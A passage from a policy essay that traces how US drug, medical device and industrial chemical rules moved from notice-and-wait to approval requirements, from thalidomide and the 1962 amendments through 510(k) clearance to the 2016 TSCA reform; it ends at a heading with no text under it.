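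All three reviewers found problems. The chemist, who could read German, spotted mistakes in Merrell's translations of the original research. The pharmacologist noted that animals absorbed very little of the drug, which might explain why it seemed harmless in them. Kelsey thought Merrell's claims went well beyond its medical evidence, since many of the thirty or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. The FDA asked for more information, and when Merrell refiled, the reviewers found more gaps.

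Early in 1961, Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. She asked Merrell for further proof of safety. In May she wrote that the company appeared to have known about the problem without being forthright about it. If a few months of the drug could injure an adult, nine months might also harm a fetus, but Merrell had studied only its use late in pregnancy. The company was unwilling to do a longer study but offered to put a warning on the label.

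Merrell kept pressing for a decision, partly because sedatives sold best around Christmas. In September 1961 it brought its clinical investigators to a meeting with the FDA. Kelsey recalled that the investigators criticized the agency until someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, and nobody had the data. On November 30, Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug over a possible link to birth defects.

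By then, 444 days had passed since the first filing. If the waiting period had never restarted, the longest postponement the act allowed would have ended in March 1961, more than eight months before the news from Germany.

Kelsey admitted that the news of birth defects surprised her. She had objected because nobody had shown the drug to be safe, which was already a valid ground for refusal under the 1938 act. Merrell also made her job easier. She suspected that it had put together a weak application because the drug's success in Europe made approval look certain. A better-prepared company might have won approval before anyone noticed the birth defects. Seidman concluded that the country had relied on luck and on a degree of dedication and courage that no system should count on.

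The rule also had a large gap for research. *Orphans in the Market* notes that companies could freely give unapproved drugs to doctors for research as long as the investigators were qualified and the label said what the drug was for. Merrell used this exemption to promote thalidomide, telling some doctors that the drug was about to go on sale and that they needn't bother much with records. Seidman reports that the company distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 physicians, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, 624 of them reportedly pregnant.

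Kelsey had believed that thirty or forty investigators had the drug. The FDA did not get the full list of investigators until April 1962, almost five months after the German withdrawal. The agency eventually linked 17 American cases of birth defects to thalidomide, including about ten from pills that Merrell had distributed for trials. Kelsey had delayed the sale of thalidomide, but she had no comparable power over its use in research.

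### How a bill about prices became a safety law

In 1959, before Merrell had filed anything, Senator Estes Kefauver began the hearings that led to the 1962 law. He chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee and wanted to know why medicines cost so much. Pharmacologists testified that most drug studies were poor, and the hearings widened from drug prices to the evidence behind the drugs. Kefauver's bill made no progress for some time, although the FDA had helped to draft reforms.

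Thalidomide and the publicity around it changed that. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a former FDA employee's review of the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, recounts how Kefauver's subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to *The Washington Post*, which presented her as a heroine in July 1962. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August. Kelsey remembered years of fighting over the drug laws suddenly ending. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October, without Kefauver's price controls.

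The law made four main changes:

1. The FDA had to make a decision. Within 180 days, unless the company agreed to a longer period, it had to approve the application or offer a hearing, and the company could not sell the drug without approval.
2. Companies had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, in addition to showing that it was safe.
3. The government gained control over trials. It could require companies to submit animal tests and other data before they gave a drug to people, and investigators had to get patients' consent, with some exceptions.
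4. Companies had to record and report harmful effects after approval, and the FDA could withdraw approval from a company that repeatedly or deliberately failed to do so.

Congress also stopped the burden of proof from shifting to the FDA after the deadline. Under the 1962 law, the FDA could withdraw a drug without proving that it was dangerous, if new evidence meant it was no longer shown to be safe or if there was no longer substantial evidence that it worked. If a drug posed an "imminent hazard", the Secretary could suspend approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

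| Rule | If the government says nothing | Burden of proof | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 act | The company sells the drug and need not file anything | On the government | A false label or the wrong strength or purity; from 1912, intent to defraud for false cures |
| 1938 act as written | The company may sell from day 60 | On the company before the deadline, then on the government | Adequate tests showing safety |
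| 1938 act as FDA staff applied it by 1960 | The company may sell, but staff write before day 60 if they have doubts | On the company for as long as it has to refile | Safety, with proof of benefit for some drugs |
| 1962 amendments | The company may not sell | On the company, before and after approval | Safety, plus controlled studies showing that the drug works |

The 1938 act made the largest change to the burden of proof. The 1962 amendments reversed the default, so a company could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA hadn't objected to its application. This changed less in practice than the law's text suggests, because companies whose applications worried the FDA were already waiting. The change most hurt companies whose applications would have gone through because the FDA had no time to object.

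Thalidomide is a better argument for some of these changes than for others. It exposed the lack of control over trials and showed how much depended on one reviewer meeting repeated deadlines. But it was a poor argument for requiring proof of effectiveness, because thalidomide did work as a sedative. That requirement came out of Kefauver's hearings. Robert Temple, an FDA official whom Meadows quotes, said thalidomide had put the drug law "in play", which gave Congress a chance to make major changes. The disaster largely determined when Congress acted, but much of the law's content came from people who had wanted reform for other reasons.

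According to Asterisk, Carpenter goes further and credits the FDA and its allies in Congress as the main drivers of both laws. They clearly had proposals ready and knew how to use a crisis. But they had spent years failing to get those proposals passed, in the 1930s and again before 1962, and both times they succeeded within months of a scandal.

The new standard applied to old drugs too. A transitional clause, which GovInfo reproduces, treated applications that had taken effect under the 1938 act as approved, even where the government had just not objected. But the FDA still had to check whether those drugs worked. Expert panels examined about 3,400 formulations between 1966 and 1969 and found only 12 percent effective for every use their makers claimed. By 1984, the FDA had concluded that about a third of the new drugs from 1938 to 1962 were ineffective. A company that had followed the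 notice rule could therefore still lose its product under the approval rule. Approval also delays useful drugs and makes them more expensive to develop, so people dispute whether it has done patients more good than harm.

### Vaccines in 1902 and British drugs after thalidomide

Vaccines and serums never went through a notice stage. In 1901, thirteen children in St. Louis died after receiving diphtheria antitoxin contaminated with tetanus, and nine children in Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus after smallpox vaccinations. The next year Congress passed the Biologics Control Act, which barred interstate sale of these products unless they came from an establishment with a federal licence. If the government didn't answer an application, the manufacturer could not sell. The manufacturer had to satisfy inspectors that its plant and products met federal standards, but it didn't have to run the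 kind of clinical trials that Congress required in 1962.

Licensing did not spread quickly from vaccines to other medicines. Congress required licenses for vaccines in 1902, required no filing for other medicines in 1906, and did not require approval for those until 1962. More deaths also did not consistently lead to stricter rules. The 22 deaths in St. Louis and Camden led to the 1902 licensing law, while the 105 deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide led only to notice-and-wait. Congress required approval in 1962 after 17 known American cases of birth defects, although it was also reacting to thousands of cases abroad.

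Britain took a different route after thalidomide, which had been on sale there since 1958. In 1963 the government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs under Sir Derrick Dunlop, a physician. The committee had no legal power to stop a drug, but the industry's trade associations promised that their members would not start clinical trials of a new drug, or sell it, against the committee's advice. Companies that kept this promise had to give the committee evidence of safety and wait for a favourable answer. The committee considered effectiveness only where it affected safety. This was informal approval, which companies had openly agreed to through their associations.

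The Medicines Act 1968 replaced the promise with a legal requirement, and licensing began in 1971. Selling a new medicine without a licence became an offence, and applicants had to satisfy the authorities about effectiveness and quality as well as safety. Companies that had cooperated with the committee had already been waiting for its answer, so the default hardly changed for them. But companies outside the agreement could no longer ignore the committee and sell anyway. Both kinds of company also gained formal rights to contest a refusal, which the voluntary system had not given them.

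## Why did notice for medical devices harden only in part?

In 1962 Congress required approval for every new drug. When it wrote a law for medical devices in 1976, it required full approval only for the riskiest new ones. For most others, a company had to notify the FDA 90 days before selling and could go ahead if it heard nothing. Congress reversed that default in 1990, so companies now have to wait for an answer. But the FDA usually decides only whether the new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. And since 1997, companies have been able to sell most low-risk devices without filing a notice.

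### A law that was on its way before the injuries

The 1938 act covered devices, but its 60-day check applied only to drugs. After 1962 the FDA avoided this limit by classing some devices as drugs, and courts allowed this for a nylon loop used to tie off blood vessels and a disk used to test antibiotics. The FDA also classed contact lenses, pregnancy tests and bone cement as drugs, according to *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health. A few devices therefore faced drug-style review before there was a separate device law.

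In September 1970 a government study group under Theodore Cooper, a federal heart-research director, recommended a separate law for devices, with stricter checks for novel and hazardous ones. Late that year the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive worn in the womb, went on sale. By 1975 it had been linked to at least 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages, along with many pelvic infections and perforations. The House committee behind the 1976 law also cited pacemaker failures and eye infections from implanted lenses.

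The Dalkon Shield did less to prompt legislation than Elixir Sulfanilamide or thalidomide. Three presidents had recognized the need for stronger powers over devices, and Cooper's group had sketched the tiers before the Shield reached the market. Dickinson (1996), a trade journalist, wrote that no disaster brought about the law and that the Dalkon controversy erupted when the drafters had nearly finished. An account from the Food and Drug Law Institute, FDLI (2019), attributes Congress's slowness to the apparent lack of a health crisis. The injuries probably helped in the House, which passed nothing until 1976 although the Senate had passed device bills in 1974 and 1975, but they don't explain why the law had three tiers.

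### Three classes and a 90-day notice

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices had to meet only general rules on matters such as labelling and manufacturing. Class II devices also had to meet a performance standard. Class III was for devices that sustain life or pose a potentially unreasonable risk, where officials knew too little to rely on general rules or a standard.

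A company with a new Class III device needed premarket approval. It had to submit full reports of its safety and effectiveness studies, and the FDA had 180 days to decide. After approval, the company needed the FDA's consent again to change the design, the label or the way it made the device.

The act automatically put every new device in Class III. A company could avoid this by showing that its device was "substantially equivalent" to one on the market before the act. The new device then went into the same class as the old one. The company made this claim in a notice under section 510(k) of the amended drug and device law, at least 90 days before it began selling. If the FDA didn't respond within those 90 days, the company could start selling.

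On paper, new devices needed full approval, with notice as the exception. The Institute of Medicine concluded that Congress never intended the 510(k) notice process to be a major check on devices before sale.

The act also had to deal with risky devices that doctors were already using. Peter Barton Hutt, a former FDA chief counsel, described this as an inherent problem of approval laws in the National Academies' *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010). Congress let old Class III devices stay on sale until the FDA called for applications, one type at a time. It also let competitors bring in equivalent products through 510(k), so that the makers of the old devices wouldn't have a monopoly in the meantime. It set no final deadline for ending this arrangement. In 2011, 35 years after the act, 25 types of Class III device could still reach the market through 510(k).

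### How a digital heart monitor can match an analog one

Congress didn't define "substantially equivalent". Dickinson reported that Hutt, the FDA's chief counsel while the law was taking shape, later admitted to having had "no idea" what the phrase meant. In 1986 the agency's guidance *Premarket Notification Review Program* set out a series of questions for judging equivalence. One of its examples is the electrocardiograph, which records the heart's electrical signals. Older machines displayed the signals in analog form, and a newer one displayed them digitally.

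1. Does the new machine have the same intended use? Yes.
2. Could the new technology affect safety or effectiveness? Yes, because a digital display might be less accurate.
3. Does it raise the same type of question as the old machine? Yes: does the display accurately show what the heart is doing?
4. Are there accepted ways to test this? Yes, on a laboratory bench.
5. Do the results show that the new machine is no worse? Yes.

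The digital machine was therefore substantially equivalent. Its maker had to show that the display was as accurate as the old one, but didn't have to run a trial on whether electrocardiographs help patients.

A device could fail the FDA's test of equivalence even if its design was familiar. Surgeons used powered aspirators to suck up blood and bone chips during operations. When companies labelled similar machines for removing body fat, the FDA found that they weren't equivalent, because suction was now the operation itself and removing large amounts of fat raised new questions, such as whether it might change the patient's metabolism.

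Chains form when the next company compares its product with the newest device. Suppose a third electrocardiograph adds software to the digital display. Its maker compares it with the digital machine, which the FDA had compared with an analog one. A fourth maker can then compare its machine with the third. Each device has to be about as good as its predecessor, but the FDA may never have examined whether the first one was safe and effective.

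Congress's Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1984 that critics called the practice of matching new devices to recent ones, instead of old ones, "piggybacking" or "equivalence creep". The office expected the practice to fade as new devices diverged from old ones, and the FDA's own lawyers said the law didn't authorize it. The 1986 guidance let it continue by treating a match with a recent device as evidence of a match with an old one.

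### Twenty hours or 1,200

The FDA had a strong reason to find devices equivalent. In 1987 it told Congress that its staff spent about 20 hours on a 510(k) notice and more than 1,200 on an application for full approval. It was receiving more than 5,000 notices and about 100 applications a year. The Institute of Medicine calculated that the agency might need one more employee for every two products it moved to full approval. At that rate, moving all 5,000 would have taken about 2,500 more people, while the FDA's device and radiation staff together had only 779 people in 1983.

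The other alternatives were also slow. The FDA had to go through a formal rulemaking with advisory committees to move a device into a lower class. It estimated that a single performance standard would take 40 years of staff time, and there were roughly 1,100 types of Class II (moderate-risk) device. It issued no standards from 1976 to 1990, so in practice these devices faced much the same controls as low-risk ones.

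Equivalence, shown through a 510(k) notice, became the main route to market. GAO, Congress's audit office, counted roughly 36,000 devices and modifications that companies had marketed after FDA review since 1976, 94 percent of them through 510(k). Even high-risk (Class III) products mostly took this route, with 1,007 reaching the market through 510(k) between 1977 and 1982 and only 128 through full approval.

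The FDA rarely refused a notice. It found the device not equivalent in only 917 of the 49,319 notices from 1989 to 1996, or 1.9 percent. That figure understates how many failed, because another 10,647 notices were still open or ended some other way. Companies had withdrawn some of these or failed to answer the FDA's questions, while others covered products that turned out to need no review.

Drug reviewers had also been short of staff, but they stretched their 60-day rule into something closer to an approval requirement. The difference was how much work a refusal created for the agency. When a drug reviewer called an application incomplete, the work went back to the company, whereas a device reviewer who found a product not equivalent might be creating 1,200 hours of work for colleagues.

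### What changed in 1990

Under the 1976 law, a late objection from the FDA could be useless. Dickinson describes a device that reached the market on day 91, five days before the FDA sent its letter blocking it.

Congress acted in response to years of criticism of the FDA rather than a single disaster. Its investigators had faulted the agency's handling of devices since 1982, and one House report called device regulation the FDA's "neglected child". GAO found that the agency learned of fewer than 1 percent of device injuries in hospitals. In February 1990, a House subcommittee attacked the FDA over the Bjork-Shiley artificial heart valve. The Institute of Medicine sees that attack as the final political push.

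The FDA wanted a new law too. It feared that a court would reject its generous reading of equivalence and force many more devices into full approval. In 1989 it asked Congress to write that reading into the statute.

The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 reversed what happened when the government didn't respond to a company's notice. Under the new definition, a device was substantially equivalent to an older one only if the government "by order has found" that it was. Without that finding, a new device stayed in Class III and needed approval before it could be sold. A company that had heard nothing by day 91 therefore couldn't legally sell its device.

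The section set no later starting date, so companies have needed an order since the act became law on November 28, 1990. In April 1992, the FDA told manufacturers in a notice, *SMDA Changes*, that they had to obtain its letter before distributing a device. That December, it added the requirement to its regulations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012), a company without an order "may not proceed to market the device".

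At the same time, Congress approved the easier standard. A company could now compare its device with almost any lawfully marketed one, so it no longer had to trace a chain of comparisons back to 1976. The FDA could ask for clinical data if the technology was different, but the test was still whether the new device was as safe and effective as the one it was compared with. Companies could choose an outdated device for the comparison, as long as the FDA hadn't removed it from the market and no court had found it in violation of the law.

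The act also made it easier to move devices down a class. The FDA had 36 months to justify keeping a daily-wear contact lens in Class III. If it didn't, it had to move the lens to the less strict Class II.

Congress also expanded reporting by hospitals and gave the FDA more power over suspect devices. Previously the FDA could hold one for up to 20 days while it asked a court to order a seizure. Now it could order a company to stop distributing a device that had a "reasonable probability" of causing death or serious harm, and then require a recall after offering a hearing.

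The new default soon delayed companies' products. The median review took just under 90 days in 1991, more than 160 in 1992 and 230 in 1993. Under the old rule, many of these products could have gone on sale on day 91. The FDA increased its 510(k) staff from 140 in 1994 to 211 in 1996, and the median returned to about 90 days. Dickinson wrote that many in the industry thought the remedy had been far worse than the problem it was meant to fix.

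This made 510(k) an approval process only in part. The trade publication MD+DI wrote that it had "morphed from a notification scheme to an approval process", which is right in that a company needs clearance before it can sell. But FDA regulations treat it as misleading for a company to imply that clearance means "official approval". The Supreme Court similarly held in 1996 that a 510(k) review was about equivalence rather than safety, and it allowed a patient to sue a manufacturer under state law over the design of a cleared device. The FDA doesn't vouch for a device it clears in the way it vouches for a drug it approves.

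### Exemptions and a new route in 1997

The next changes loosened the notice requirement. In December 1994 the FDA stopped requiring notices for 148 types of Class I device, in a rule titled *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification for Certain Classified Devices*. Republicans had just won control of Congress, and device companies were pressing for relief from delays.

The Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 exempted most Class I devices and some in Class II from advance notice, because Congress wanted the agency to concentrate on riskier products. Companies no longer had to notify the FDA and wait before selling exempt devices, though they still had to follow the general rules on manufacturing and labelling. Where a device with new technology still needed clearance, the FDA had to ask for the "least burdensome" evidence that would settle whether to clear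 it.

The act also created the De Novo route for devices with no predecessor. Until then, a simple new device could end up in Class III just because nobody had sold anything like it before 1976. Under De Novo, a company could ask the FDA to put a low- or moderate-risk device in Class I or II. If the FDA agreed, later companies could use that device for comparison. At first, a company had to file a 510(k) notice and have the FDA reject it before it could apply. Congress removed this requirement in 2012.

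De Novo lowered the standard of proof, but a company still cannot sell a device without a favourable decision. The combined effect of the three laws varies by type of device.

| If the FDA is silent 90 days after filing | 1976 law | After 1990 | After 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, similar to an older device | The company may sell | It must wait | It usually doesn't have to file |
| Moderate risk, similar to an older device | The company may sell | It must wait | It must wait, unless the type is exempt |
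| Low or moderate risk, with no predecessor | It must wait | It must wait | It must wait, but can use De Novo |
| High risk, similar to a pre-1976 device | The company may sell, until the FDA calls for full approval | It must wait for clearance, or for approval once the FDA calls for it | Same as after 1990 |
| High risk, with no predecessor | It must wait for full approval | It must wait for full approval | It must wait for full approval |

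### Hips, mesh and a rejected recommendation

Metal-on-metal hip implants showed why it was dangerous to leave high-risk devices in the transitional arrangement. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, got 510(k) clearance for its ASR XL hip in 2005. The metal parts could wear against each other and shed debris into the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one. British registry data suggested that roughly one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

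The 1976 law let the FDA require full approval for this type of hip without any new legislation. The FDA didn't issue the order until February 2016, 40 years after Congress had told it to work through the old Class III devices.

Surgeons had long used surgical mesh to repair hernias when, in 2002, the FDA cleared a mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina as a moderate-risk (Class II) device. Between 2008 and 2010, the FDA received 1,503 reports of injuries, deaths and malfunctions linked to mesh for prolapse. In January 2016 it moved mesh for this use into Class III, the high-risk class, and gave companies already selling it 30 months to apply for approval. In April 2019 it ordered the last two manufacturers to stop selling, because they hadn't shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. Hernia mesh remained in Class II.

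Between the hip recall and these decisions, the Institute of Medicine had called for a much larger change. In 2011, after a review the FDA had requested, its committee advised the agency to develop a process to replace 510(k) for moderate-risk devices, because it found that 510(k) was designed to measure a new device's similarity to an older one. A clearance therefore usually involved no finding that either device was safe or effective. The committee didn't conclude that cleared devices were generally dangerous, and it accepted that long use gave doctors some confidence in the older ones.

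The FDA declined to abolish 510(k), saying it would improve the process instead. Congress kept it in the 2012 device law. The committee had recommended a new framework without designing one, so supporters of replacing 510(k) had no finished alternative to offer.

### Why comparison survived

The number of devices was the most practical obstacle to replacing 510(k). PolicyRisk (2026) puts clearances at roughly 3,500 a year. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) reports that 98 percent of the devices that need review before sale go through 510(k), while about 2 percent go through full approval or a variant for rare conditions. If that split still holds, the FDA approves about 70 devices a year through those two harder routes. Requiring full approval for the rest would multiply that workload by about fifty.

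Companies had also adapted to the order requirement. Shapiro's article defends comparison as the right approach for most devices, and in 2011 the industry's trade groups opposed replacing it. A company with a clearance has a short route for its next model, but its competitors can use the same route because a clearance gives no exclusive right to sell.

User fees made the arrangement more stable. In 2002 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their filings, and it has renewed the programme every five years since. In return the agency accepts targets, which once included finishing 90 percent of 510(k) reviews within 90 days. The fees pay for review but not for monitoring devices after sale. The Institute warned that the FDA had come to depend on this money and was diverting resources from other work to keep it. A regulator that depends on fees for fast clearances has little reason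 to abandon those clearances, although the fees can't explain how 510(k) survived before 2002.

Risk classes let officials respond to a scandal without rewriting the whole system, which also matters for designing AI rules. The FDA could require approval for one use of mesh and leave other uses alone. It could also drop the notice requirement for a device that had caused little trouble. But this only works if someone moves devices between classes. The metal-on-metal hip was in Class III all along, and companies could still sell it by comparing it to a device already on the market.

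### Europe's stricter certificates

The European Union reached a middle tier differently. Since the 1990s, manufacturers of most moderate- and high-risk devices have needed a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private organization that a national government has designated to check compliance. Manufacturers of most low-risk devices declare their own compliance. A company that needs a certificate can't sell its device if the notified body doesn't respond, so the EU's default was already close to the one Congress adopted in 1990.

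In March 2010, French authorities took Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) breast implants off the market. The company had filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality system, but PIP hid the industrial silicone from TÜV Rheinland's inspectors.

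The scandal added momentum to a reform that the European Commission was already preparing, and the EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation in 2017. The regulation requires more clinical evidence, closer government supervision of notified bodies and unannounced factory inspections. To avoid a new clinical study by comparing its implant with a competitor's, a company now generally needs a contract giving it full access to the competitor's technical files. The regulation kept private certification but raised the standard of proof and tightened oversight of the certifiers.

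The EU's Medical Device Regulation began to apply in May 2021, and notified bodies, the organizations that certify devices, couldn't keep up with the work. In 2023, the EU feared that hospitals would run short of devices, so it gave many older products until the end of 2027 or 2028 to meet the new rules.

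## Why did notice for new chemicals take forty years to become a review the agency must finish?

In October 1976, less than five months after the device law, Congress set the same 90-day wait for new industrial chemicals. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and could start manufacturing on day 91 if it heard nothing. Congress reversed that default for devices after 14 years but didn't reverse it for chemicals until 2016.

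Pressure for the change grew for 25 years after a court threw out most of EPA's ban on asbestos, though no single disaster forced it. Some of that pressure eventually came from the chemical industry.

### A notice that needed no tests

Under the *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976), a company's notice had to identify the chemical, describe its uses and expected volume, and include any test results the company already had. The company didn't have to run new tests unless an EPA testing rule covered the chemical.

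EPA could extend the wait by up to 90 days. If it knew too little about a chemical and wanted to restrict it, it had to go through several steps:

1. It had to find that it lacked the information for a reasoned evaluation.
2. It also had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies would make a lot of it and people or the environment would be substantially exposed.
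3. It had to propose an order at least 45 days before the notice period ended.
4. If the company filed objections within 30 days, the order didn't take effect. EPA then had to ask a federal court for an injunction, unless the objections had changed its mind.

Uncertainty alone, which had been enough to block a drug under the 1938 law, wasn't enough to block a chemical.

EPA faced a similar obstacle when it wanted companies to run tests. It had to issue a formal rule based on a finding of either possible risk or large production and exposure. For chemicals not made in large amounts, EPA therefore needed evidence of possible risk before it could require the studies that would show whether they were dangerous. By 2005 EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already in use when its reviews began, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005).

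Companies had little reason to test their chemicals voluntarily. GAO reported that testing could take more than a year and that some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies also had to report any substantial risk they found, which discouraged them from looking. Only about 15 percent of notices included health or safety data. EPA filled the gap with computer models that compared a new chemical with others of similar structure. The models worked better for some properties than others. In a 2001 industry study of one group of chemicals, they predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very accurately but were wrong about toxicity to algae in roughly a quarter of cases.

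From 1979, EPA also negotiated voluntary testing agreements with companies instead of issuing rules. A federal court ruled in 1984 that these agreements broke the law. The court reasoned that by negotiating, EPA had shown it thought tests were necessary, so it had to start writing a rule or publish its reasons for not doing so. EPA switched to agreements that it considered enforceable, but by 2005 these covered only about 60 chemicals.

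### What happened to 40,000 notices

Companies filed 40,151 notices for new chemicals between 1979 and June 2016, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. EPA issued 1,729 consent orders that let a company make its chemical on agreed conditions. Companies withdrew another 2,082 notices when faced with EPA action. After its reviews, EPA also issued 1,557 rules requiring a new notice before anyone put the chemical to a significant new use. Even if none of these cases overlap, they make up only 13 percent of the notices.

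Most of the other chemicals went ahead without a finding. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* puts the share that the agency "dropped" from review at 80 percent. (TSCA is the act's usual abbreviation.) EPA staff screened the notices first, but the agency never had to conclude that a chemical was safe enough to sell.

The withdrawals show that EPA had some informal power. Officials told GAO that when EPA asked for tests on a chemical with uncertain sales prospects, the company would often drop it because sales might not cover the cost of testing. But EPA couldn't keep restarting the review period, as drug reviewers had before 1962. If a company refused to cooperate, the agency had at most 180 days before it had to go to court.

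### The asbestos ban that failed

The case that discredited the act concerned asbestos, which was already on the market. EPA began work on it in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies and in 1989 banned most asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method, and cost about $450 million to $800 million.

In October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the asbestos rule back to EPA in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. Under the act, EPA had to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would adequately control a risk. The court read this to mean that EPA had to begin with mild measures such as labels, work out the costs and benefits of each step, and show that none of the milder steps was enough before it could impose a ban. EPA had compared only a world with no new rules and a world with no asbestos manufacturing.

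The judges found other faults. EPA had calculated lives saved only up to 2000, though asbestos diseases can take decades to appear. Its ban on asbestos pipe would save about three lives, at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. The agency hadn't weighed the dangers of likely substitutes, some of which also cause cancer. It had introduced an important method of estimating exposure only after the public hearings had closed.

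A more careful agency could have avoided several of these mistakes, but the ladder was a deeper problem. EPA had spent ten years on a substance it considered potentially cancer-causing at every level of exposure, and still hadn't done enough analysis. Anyone planning to ban a less notorious chemical could expect to do at least as much work with weaker evidence.

Part of the ban survived because the court had said that EPA could ban products that companies no longer made. Environmental Law Reporter (1992) reproduces the court's later ruling on how this applied to the ban's first stage. But Rothschild (2024) writes that many came to regard the act as a "dead letter". By 2005 EPA had used its main power over existing chemicals on only five substances or groups of substances, most recently in 1990.

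### Why the industry wanted a stronger federal law

The 1976 act overrode state rules mainly where EPA had acted. EPA rarely acted, so states could write their own. In 2008 California, Maine and Washington passed laws on hazardous chemicals in consumer or children's products. A company that sold nationwide could face different restrictions in each state, with no federal decision to override them.

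Europe changed its rules too, when the EU adopted REACH in 2006. The regulation made companies supply safety data on both old and new chemicals. GAO had pointed out a year earlier that the proposed regulation could force American exporters to produce data for Europe, and that EPA could then demand copies. Once large companies already had to collect the data, they had less reason to oppose an American law that required it.

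In a 2005 report, GAO urged Congress to consider giving EPA more power. Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat and one of the three senators who had requested the report, went on to sponsor several reform bills. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby, endorsed modernizing the act in 2009. Lautenberg agreed on a compromise bill with the Republican David Vitter in May 2013 and died two weeks later. The House passed the final version in May 2016 by 403 votes to 12, and President Obama signed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act that June.

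The 2016 law gave EPA new powers and deadlines and removed the "least burdensome" requirement. In return, EPA's decisions on a chemical would override more state restrictions, and states generally couldn't add new ones while EPA was evaluating a high-priority chemical. Toxic-Free Future, a campaign group, complained in *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* that the law "unduly infringed" state authority, but thought states kept enough of it to continue leading. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, praised the law in *2016 Amendments to TSCA Chemical Review Process* (2021) for protecting health and supporting economic growth.

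Yen and Bowers (2021), in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, attribute the reform partly to long-standing concerns about EPA's authority. Those concerns explain why people wanted a new law, but not why it passed in 2016, when the asbestos ruling was already 25 years old. The industry's change of position fits the timing better. It also helps explain why the notice rule changed, even though the asbestos case did not involve new chemicals. Once the main parties had agreed to reopen the act, Congress rewrote the rules for new chemicals as well as existing ones.

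### A refund instead of permission

The U.S. Code now says that a company may make a new chemical only after EPA has reviewed its notice, made a determination and taken any action that the determination requires. EPA must choose among three broad answers:

- The chemical presents an unreasonable risk. EPA must then act to protect against it, by limiting the chemical or banning it.
- EPA has too little information, or the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or production and exposure will be substantial. EPA must then issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical as far as necessary.
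- The chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". The company may start at once, even if the 90 days haven't run out.

If EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, unless the company caused the delay. EPA must still make its decision, and the company must wait for it. The maximum review period is still 180 days.

The burden of proof also shifted toward the company. EPA must reach a conclusion on every notice, and too little information now leads to an order, which the company can no longer cancel by objecting. EPA can also order tests it needs for a review without first finding a risk. It may not consider costs when it judges the risk.

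This is an approval rule, though it requires much less evidence than the one for drugs. A company still doesn't have to submit a standard set of studies, and EPA can clear a chemical based on its models.

Eight years later, EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) wrote the new default into the agency's regulations. It also changed the exemption for companies that planned to make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year. Previously, they could apply for the exemption and go ahead after 30 days if EPA hadn't answered. Now they need EPA's approval too.

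### One law, very different results

From June 2016 to April 1, 2025, EPA completed 2,267 reviews under the new law. It let 34 percent of the chemicals onto the market without restrictions and 44 percent with them. Companies withdrew another 21 percent. EPA kept only 23 chemicals off the market, either outright or until it had more data, and a court later vacated nine of those orders.

Restrictions are much more common than before 2016, when consent orders followed about 4 percent of notices. But the agency very rarely refuses a chemical outright, and for most companies the new law brought conditions and delay.

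The statute also leaves EPA a lot of discretion. Of the chemicals it finished reviewing, EPA cleared 66 percent without restrictions in fiscal year 2019, under President Trump, and 14 percent in 2023, under President Biden. Congress didn't change the act in between. The mix of chemicals may account for some of the gap, but a drop that large suggests that a company's chances depend heavily on how the people in charge interpret "not likely".

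### The backlog

EPA estimates that having to make a finding on every notice increased its workload about fivefold. The agency also started with a backlog of 337 notices whose reviews restarted in 2016, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Tracking Progress Premanufacture Notices (PMNs)*. From fiscal year 2021 to 2023, companies filed 666 notices and EPA completed 476 reviews.

On May 28, 2026, the EPA had 453 new chemicals under review, according to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026). Of those reviews, 416 had passed the 90-day deadline, and 307 had stalled for more than a year. Under the pre-2016 rules, most of the companies waiting on these reviews could have started manufacturing long ago.

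The council uses these figures to judge EPA's performance, but some of the delay comes from companies. In April 2025, 136 of the 427 pending notices were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. Staffing also affects the delay, as it did for devices after 1990.

Filings have also fallen, from 450 notices in fiscal year 2017 to 192 in 2024. Applications for low-volume exemptions fell over the same period, so companies haven't simply moved to the easier route. The council takes the decline as a sign that the law discourages new chemistry. The figures can't show how many of the missing chemicals would have been useful or harmful.

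### Attempts to loosen the review

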